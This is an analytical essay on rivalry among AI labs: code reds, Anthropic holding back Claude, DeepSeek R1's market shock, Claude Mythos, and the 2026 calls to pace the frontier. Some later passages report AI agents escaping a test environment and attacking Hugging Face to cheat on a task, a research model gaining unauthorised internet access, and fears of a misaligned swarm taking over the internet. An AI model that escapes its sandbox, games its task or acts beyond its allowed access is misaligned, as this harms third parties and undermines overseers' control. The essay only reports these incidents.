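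Lightcap played down the alarm at a conference on 9 December. He said that many businesses occasionally use code reds and that this one was "a way of forcing company focus", which he found "quite refreshing" at a company "doing a bazillion things" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). An executive in his position would want to sound calm, but he was probably right about the effect on focus. Managers who have wanted for months to cut side projects can do so much more easily when Google has just launched something impressive, and to that extent Gemini 3 was a pretext.

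Axios described GPT-5.3, which OpenAI was about to release in February 2026, as the product of Altman's December code red. This is more plausible than the same claim about GPT-5.2, because the team had almost three months, but much of the research behind GPT-5.3 was probably under way by December too.

The two code reds also involved different tradeoffs. Google lowered its bar for some products, while OpenAI is known to have mainly put off a source of revenue and its work on agents. Agents act on their own, so many safety researchers worry about them more than about chatbots. OpenAI's code red was meant to speed the company up, but for a few weeks it may have slowed the riskier part of its work.

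By this time OpenAI and Anthropic were also watching each other closely. Reuters reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's success with them, and that OpenAI put more people on its coding product after Anthropic improved its own in late 2025. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, "and vice versa". The two companies also competed over their stock-market listings. Anthropic announced a confidential filing with regulators on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI announced its own a week later. OpenAI had clearly been preparing for longer than that, since it had told some investors it might list in September. Altman said publicly that he didn't want to rush, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that he had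 clashed with his finance chief over the tight schedule and told her to figure it out or hire different bankers.

### Holding back a model

In 2022, Anthropic decided not to release Claude, to try to avoid setting off a race between AI companies. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying in February 2026 that the company had feared starting an "arms race" that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He said that waiting was "very commercially expensive" and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He had given a similar account to the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that Anthropic arguably could have seized "the ChatGPT moment" itself.

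Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the episode to illustrate *costly signals*. CSET defines these as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it backs down or breaks its promise. This potential loss makes them believable. Any lab can announce that it cares about safety, but a lab that only pretended to care would be less willing to give up revenue to prove it.

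The CSET researchers distinguish four ways of paying:

- A sender *ties its hands* by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- *Sunk costs* are priced in from the start, such as the cost of building a testing centre.
- *Installment costs* fall due in the future, as when a developer agrees to lasting checks on its systems.
- *Reducible costs* are paid up front, but the sender can earn them back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

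They classed Anthropic's delay as an installment cost. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. They contrasted this with OpenAI, which had published a long and frank account of GPT-4's dangers. They thought the earlier launch of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had never meant as a signal, had overshadowed that account.

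Anthropic's restraint could only work as a signal if OpenAI knew about it, but Anthropic did not explain it until March 2023, the month it released Claude. In November 2022, when the explanation might have mattered, Altman heard a rumour that Anthropic had a chatbot, but not that Anthropic was deliberately withholding it. He therefore received a signal that Anthropic was ahead without learning of its restraint. If Reuters's account is right, the rumour helped start the kind of race that Anthropic had withheld the model to avoid.

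Amodei estimates that by waiting "probably the world gained a few months". That is fair if the alternative was releasing Claude in the summer of 2022, and if the public would have taken to it as it later took to ChatGPT. But if Anthropic had never trained Claude, OpenAI might have kept to its plan for March, so by that comparison the world may have lost a few months. Withholding a model does less to prevent a race than not building it, and the benefit of withholding shrinks further once competitors hear that the model exists.

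The CSET paper itself became a signal. Toner was on OpenAI's board when she and her coauthors published it in October 2023. Altman complained that it criticised OpenAI's safety efforts while praising its biggest rival. He reprimanded her and told colleagues, in an email seen by The New York Times, that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner replied that the paper was an academic study of how hard it is for the public to read the intentions of countries and companies. According to a New Yorker report summarised in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman then tried to have her removed by setting directors against one another. The board fired him in November, and he returned within days.

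The paper probably didn't cause the firing. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said on a podcast that year that the four directors who voted to fire Altman had concluded, after years of innocent-sounding explanations, that they couldn't believe what he told them. The quarrel over the paper brought that distrust to a crisis. Toner had her own conduct to defend, but McCauley supported her account, testifying under oath that Altman had lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner gone.

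Anthropic's restraint did not last, and its leaders never quite promised it would. In March 2023 the company said it was releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk, which suggests that Claude was still somewhat ahead. Amodei has since called the delay a "one-time overhang" that ended once someone else had started the race. Critics say Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and employees the impression that the company would only release models weaker than the best available. If so, Anthropic had dropped that policy by March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. In April 2026 it again held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, this time publicly.

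## Cheap rival models, and the American reaction to DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, its best model, for anyone to download and modify. R1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, a few months earlier. OpenAI hid o1's working and charged developers $60 per million tokens (pieces of words) it produced, while DeepSeek showed R1's working and charged $2.19. A week after R1's release, American technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value in a day.

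### What R1 matched

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a language model it had released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training method, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The researchers gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded right answers without showing it human solutions. During training, an early version's score on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

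The finished R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and some kinds of programming. It scored 79.8% on the AIME against o1's 79.2%, and fixed 49.2% of the real software bugs in a standard test against o1's 48.9%. It did clearly worse on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%) and on editing code in several programming languages (53.3% against 61.7%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because its researchers had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Anyone could check R1's scores by downloading the model. By 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the rankings, adjusted for writing style, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

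DeepSeek was therefore close behind OpenAI. For each downloadable model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since the release of the first closed model with the same score. The gap for R1 was 130 days, counted from OpenAI's release of a preview of o1 in September 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, but its release did not set off a sell-off in Nvidia shares. R1 stood out less for its scores than for its Chinese origin and apparently low cost, whereas Llama was American and Meta was known to spend heavily.

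### What the $5.6 million paid for

The cost that newspapers quoted for R1 was the cost of V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek trained V3 for a little under two months on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export controls.

The researchers warned that this figure covered only the official training run and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a model to see how much it mattered.) The figure also excluded salaries, and because it was calculated as if the chips were rented, it is a poor guide to the cost of owning them. A later revision of the R1 paper put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, calculated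 the same way.

Within those limits the figure is believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek saved more chip time by doing much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's design and predicted about 2.5 million hours of chip time, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 therefore fit the known relationship between computing and quality. Within days of the market fall, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote on his website that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs. He was arguing for tighter chip controls at the time, but the formulas support his claim about V3.

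A rival's low training cost is better evidence of its speed than of its position. Test scores had already shown roughly where DeepSeek stood. The new information was that a company with 2,048 restricted chips could train a model like V3 in eight weeks, and so could in principle train about six a year. A lab that can absorb five failed runs can follow each American release quickly, and export controls will slow it less than their designers hoped.

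The $5.6 million excludes the cost of the experiments DeepSeek ran between one big model and the next. That is the spending most useful to a rival for judging DeepSeek's speed, because how fast a lab improves depends largely on how many such experiments it runs. Cheap training made DeepSeek faster, but the company also made its competitors faster by publishing its methods, which American labs with far more chips could use too.

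### A quiet month and a bad Monday

The $5.6 million figure had been public since late December 2024, a month before the alarm. V3 was already a strong model. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, it roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 on a combined measure. Investors ignored V3, and they ignored R1 too for most of a week, while specialists tried it out and DeepSeek's free app climbed Apple's American download chart.

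On Sunday 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost about $600 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts's commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, attributes the fall to investors learning that a competitive model needed less computing, and that American companies faced stiffer Chinese competition, than they had assumed. Neither fact was new that Monday, so investors were probably also reacting to one another and to seeing a Chinese app at the top of the chart, much as Google had reacted more to ChatGPT's users than to its technology.

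People drew opposite conclusions from R1. Calling it a Sputnik moment implied a need to spend more, but the investors who sold Nvidia were betting that AI companies would spend less. President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" and in the same speech welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which sells computing, invoked the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource when it becomes cheaper. Sam Altman called R1 impressive, wrote that computing mattered more than ever, and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

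David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had *distilled* OpenAI's models, which means training on their answers. In its revised paper, DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies adding such material on purpose. If DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's answers, its low cost would be evidence of how quickly it could follow a leader, but not much evidence of whether it could overtake one.

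### What came first

The most dramatic American moves of that month could not have been responses to the panic. Trump had repealed Biden's AI order a week before it. On 21 January, six days before Nvidia's fall, he stood with Altman and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. A project of that size takes time to arrange. Microsoft had announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year. On 24 January, Meta raised its planned spending for 2025 to between $60 billion and $65 billion.

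In the first week of February, Alphabet, Google's parent, announced $75 billion of investment for the year, and Amazon announced about $100 billion. Both came after the panic, but large companies don't draw up annual budgets in ten days. R1 might have added a little to these figures, but it clearly didn't make anyone cut back, which is what the investors who sold Nvidia had feared.

Altman's promise to bring releases forward is harder to match to an actual release. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, in line with a plan that predated R1. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman had written that the company had finished the model and planned to ship it in "a couple of weeks". OpenAI's research tool, which followed on 2 February, might have come out early, but nobody has shown that it did. R1 may have influenced OpenAI's decision to price o3-mini 63%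 below the model it replaced, though prices for a given level of quality were already falling quickly.

The clearest case of R1 triggering a response was a small one, OpenAI's decision to show users more of its models' working. OpenAI had hidden o1's full working, partly so that competitors could not copy it. Answering questions on Reddit on 31 January, Altman said that OpenAI would soon show much more, and added, "credit to R1 for updating us". It did so within a week. DeepSeek had shown that users liked to see the working, and OpenAI had less reason to guard a method that anyone could now read about.

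In the same session Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing models openly, but that changing this was not its highest priority. OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model (the parameters needed to run it) since GPT-2 in 2019. In March it announced that it would do so again, and Epoch AI dates the resulting model, gpt-oss-120b, to 5 August 2025. Meta had been giving away strong models since 2023 without OpenAI doing the same, so the change a few weeks after R1 suggests that R1 at least sped up the decision and quite possibly prompted it.

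### Export rules and official papers

The effect on export rules is less clear. The Biden administration had already issued its widest set of chip rules on 13 January, a week before R1 came out. The Trump administration withdrew them in May. In April it required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had designed for China after the H800 was banned. Nvidia told investors in a filing that the government was concerned H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It did not mention DeepSeek. But the H20 is good at running reasoning models, so R1 made the chip look more important and may have hastened the restriction.

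Other documents do name the company. In February 2025 two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek's app from government devices. In March OpenAI wrote in its advice on the AI Action Plan that "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". In April the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek that recommended stronger export controls. The report cannot have prompted the H20 restriction, which Nvidia had disclosed the day before. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests DeepSeek's models by name. These results are modest compared with those of 1958, as Congress passed no equivalent of that year's National Defense Education Act in response to DeepSeek.

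### The quarrel over Sputnik

Two think tanks rejected the Sputnik comparison within days. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, by Yasir Atalan, points out that DeepSeek depended on American chips and that Chinese and American researchers build on each other's published work. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had reached orbit largely without American help. Atalan concludes that R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet", but that the next Chinese breakthrough might be one unless Washington invested in infrastructure, encouraged open models and rethought its export controls.

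Roberts, writing for RUSI, bases more of the argument on access to chips. DeepSeek had bought its H800s before the United States banned their sale in October 2023, so the controls might not yet have had their full effect. DeepSeek's founder had named access to chips as the company's biggest problem. Western companies also knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could apply them with more computing power. Roberts thought China was unlikely to overtake the United States in the medium term if scale remained decisive. A real Sputnik moment might come instead from Chinese factories and offices using AI better, or from a Chinese advance by some method other than scaling.

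Atalan also asserts that the Chinese government probably orchestrated R1's release and the releases by three other Chinese labs that month. Atalan's only evidence is that the releases came close together before the Lunar New Year. Companies hurrying to finish work before the country's longest holiday would produce the same pattern. The claim looks like an example of the tendency Jervis described to see a single plan in another country's separate decisions.

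The case for the comparison depends on what one means by it. Roberts defines a Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses American capabilities, and R1 fails that test. But Sputnik itself did not show that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which is what frightened Americans most. If a Sputnik moment is a shock that changes how a country sees its rival, Andreessen had a point. Before January 2025 many Americans assumed that Chinese labs were far behind and that the chip controls would keep them there, and Atalan agrees that the gap turned out narrower than people had thought. (Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and had campaigned against regulating them, so the phrase suited him.)

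R1 shocked Americans, as Sputnik had, but they mostly carried on with what they had been doing. Sputnik helped advance an education bill that the House had blocked for years, whereas the money for AI was already on its way when R1 came out in January 2025.

### The gap in late 2026

Nearly two years of measurements by groups including Epoch AI, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now allow a check on what people predicted. Epoch AI collects its work on the subject in *Open-weight models*, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on hacking ability. Some measurements compare countries, and others compare downloadable ("open-weight") models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap a good deal because most of the best open models are Chinese.

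| Source | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | R1 at its release, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
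| Epoch AI | Hacking ability of open models, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure probably better reflects general ability. The post also found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, but in Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 and several models released after R1 came closer than R1 did.

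Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 because a month passed with no better open model, not because the model got worse. Alarm on release day is therefore a reaction to the lag at its smallest. A small difference in scores can also correspond to a substantial lag in months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, which Caixin Global (2026) reported under a headline about near parity. In the same month, CAISI found DeepSeek eight months behind.

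The alarmists' forecast that China would leap ahead has not come true. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and the strongest publicly available models still are in December 2026. Roberts was right about that, but the export controls have not opened the wide gap that his argument about chips might have suggested. By most of these measures, Chinese labs have stayed within four to eight months of the frontier. AISI found that the lag in hacking ability had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

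The investors who sold Nvidia were the most mistaken. By July 2025 the company was worth $4 trillion, more than before the fall, and Stanford's 2026 index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. R1 seems to have mattered less as a product than as news. SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that nobody had used it for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, given how many people downloaded the model, but R1 didn't take the American labs' business customers.

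DeepSeek is no longer the Chinese company that worries Americans most. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 set off a similar alarm in July 2026, and Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that it could narrow the American lead to "weeks". By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was just over nine weeks behind when Moonshot released its weights, twelve days after launch. On launch day, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 to that model's 58 on a leading index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

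## Unreleased models, and the calls to slow down in 2026

Anyone who doubted DeepSeek R1's capabilities could download the model and test it. But several of the alarms of 2026 were about models that only the developer and perhaps a few chosen partners could try, so rivals had to judge the developer's internal capability from what it chose to tell them.

A company can announce a model and decline to sell it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April, or publish a mathematical proof and credit a model it hasn't released. Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that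 OpenAI said on 6 September it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern".

Outsiders can't check these figures the way they can check a proof. Anthropic's estimate relied on ratings from its own models, and there is no common scale for comparing it with OpenAI's intern. A rival who takes the figures at face value will still be alarmed, because a lab whose models do its research should keep getting faster.

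### Claude Mythos Preview

In its system card for Mythos, a published record of the model's tests, Anthropic reported "a striking leap in scores" over its previous best model. It gave the size of the leap as its reason for not releasing Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it shared the model with eleven organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. They included Apple, JPMorganChase and Google, a direct competitor. In a comment translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the Chinese technology account Cyber Zen Heart found it odd that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is".

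OpenAI claimed in a note to some of its investors that week that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). Two days after the Mythos announcement, The Week's *OpenAI plans rival to Anthropic's 'dangerous' new AI model 'Mythos'* (2026) reported that OpenAI had nearly finished a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. On 14 April OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer requests about hacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called the release, in effect, "a direct response" to Glasswing.

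OpenAI was already building its model before Mythos, since no company could get one nearly finished in two days. Its access programme for defenders also dated from February. Mythos may well have determined the date and wording of the launch, and it is the most likely trigger for the note to investors. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) does not name Anthropic, but OpenAI's statement there that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" reads like a reply to Anthropic, which had just picked eleven organisations.

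OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities by 5 May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so OpenAI must have been well into developing it when Anthropic announced Mythos. People who concluded in April that Anthropic was far ahead were comparing what Anthropic had internally with what OpenAI had deployed. OpenAI's managers knew what the company had in development, so they had less reason to worry than its investors did.

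Some people doubted the signal. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported suspicions that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone, and that outside analysis had made the advance look less fearsome. Anthropic said its only motive was safety. In a Chinese article that ChinaTalk translated, a writer for Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, joked that selling access to models makes money but "collecting protection money makes money too".

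### Washington and Beijing

The American government changed its conduct more visibly than OpenAI did. CBS News reported in *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* that Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the heads of large banks to discuss Mythos. The Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but on 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to the model.

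By early May the White House was weighing an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Mythos triggered the debate over vetting. The administration had spent a year undoing Biden's work on AI safety, and it is hard to see what else would have changed its mind so fast. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without any power to block them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A week later infighting had stalled the White House's plans, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The debate was more about checks on American companies than about ways to speed them up.

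In June, the US government cut off foreigners' access to Mythos. *China may have accessed Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed the model. Allies lost access too, and officials in Japan suggested they might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, Fortune (2026) reported. A restriction partly aimed at China may have helped OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival.

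Chinese observers mostly believed Anthropic. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC wrote that Glasswing's members could use Mythos to repair their systems while Chinese companies had to search for the same flaws unaided, which might widen the gap. Founder Park's writer wrote that trailing labs can't train on the outputs of a model that isn't for sale, and will struggle to learn how it works. If so, withholding a model both frightens trailing labs and slows them down.

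Chinese officials feared that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They were drafting possible sanctions against American AI companies in case Washington acted first. Sanctions on Anthropic would have been mostly symbolic, since it doesn't operate in China. These reports don't show any Chinese lab changing its schedule because of Mythos. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks. Anthropic sold Opus 4.8, unlike Mythos.

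### Word of a rival's proof

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether these equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that they can, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*

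The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had not yet published. Buckmaster says that OpenAI heard about their work and then took up their method. He had also been using OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, which raised the question of whether the company's model had learned from his prompts. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, heavily assisted by AI, for the case with no outside force. The proof shows they had a serious approach, though two months had passed by then.

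OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work and says that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model. Ding cites OpenAI's own account that it started a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That is compatible with its denial, since a company can hear that a problem is close to being solved without learning the method. The computer check shows that the proof is correct, but not where the idea came from.

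According to OpenAI's own testimony, the rumour was a trigger for the effort, whichever account of the method is right. The best evidence on the method would be records, held by OpenAI, of when the agents first tried it and which conversations the model had trained on.

Acting on the rumour took very little time. In Ding's model, the threshold for hurrying falls as the cost of hurrying falls. If Birch's cost drops from 6 to 3, its threshold falls from 50% to (3 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 12.5%. A lab that can put thousands of agents on a problem for four days can therefore justify acting on a rumour that its managers think is probably false. If somebody is reported to have a solution, the lab also has reason to think its own search is likely to succeed.

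### Rivals in the safety rules

Developers' published safety policies also take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before releasing a model with dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that it might relax those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

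To use the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it added little to the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Critics object that the least careful developer can still lower the standard, because it is easy to be more protective than a company with no safeguards. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. However, the clause applies only after a rival has released a model, which outsiders can examine, so a rumour about an unreleased one would not be enough.

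In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

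According to Time, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it thought both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Unlike in the cases so far, a perceived lead here calls for more caution. The weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead. Leads among American labs are short and hard to measure, so a company under commercial pressure could honestly conclude that it had none.

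In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

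In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends staying in front as part of a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes its safety practices attractive to others. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in it. He says this works better for the leader, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race toward superintelligence along with it, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei grants in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He doesn't estimate how much influence Anthropic would lose by dropping back, and the disagreement depends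 on this.

### The campaign for pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,386 signatures. They warned that automated research might make AI too capable for anyone to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing down, though they did not ask for a pause. Their reason was that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

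That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on their assigned task. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. But no agreement stopped the companies from overtaking one another. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and five days later it published the Navier–Stokes proof, which an even stronger model had produced.

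OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Scott Bessent gave the government's view the same day: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

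Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He said it was a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

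He also explained why he had not supported slowing down in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act in the world in any coherent way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

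- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Within a day, OpenAI's Altman, xAI's Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had agreed with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Hassabis had already proposed an industry body to test frontier models, and Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing. Connor Martin, the Council's expert, thought the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down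 without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage.

OpenAI did stop alone soon afterwards, but because of an accident. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It ended the pause once it had dealt with a fault in its own systems. According to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Nobody has shown that a competitor slowed down to match the pause.

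### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. No security incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

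Anthropic was postponing the training of a model, though some headlines described this as a pause in releasing one. It was also more open than it had been about holding back Claude in 2022. This time rivals learned directly about the delay, its length and its purpose. Competitors could slow down too with less fear of losing ground, but any that wanted to catch up now knew they had at least six weeks.

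Six weeks is a substantial delay at that spacing, and it is the clearest case in 2026 of a company slowing down without an accident to explain it. Rivalry still limited how far Anthropic would go. Amodei proposed that a law might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own. The difference is a rough guide to how much caution the company thinks it can exercise alone. Amodei also still rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so his fear of China limits how far he would slow down, much as Bessent's does.

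Alarm at the technology outweighed fear of a rival for a few weeks at a time. OpenAI's two pauses followed failures it could hardly ignore, and it launched a flagship model about two weeks after announcing the first pause. The companies' leaders quickly agreed on a general slowdown in which none of them would lose their position, but they have so far done much less than they agreed to.

Sceptics also doubt Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader gains if everyone slows at once, because it keeps its lead. That would explain Anthropic's support for industry-wide limits, but not a delay it imposed only on itself. Siegler listed other cynical explanations for the August lull, including that Anthropic wanted to cut spending or was short of computing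 power. Postponing a large training run would save money and free chips for paying customers, but it would not require Anthropic to move more than 100 people, some of them senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security, as Amodei says it is doing.

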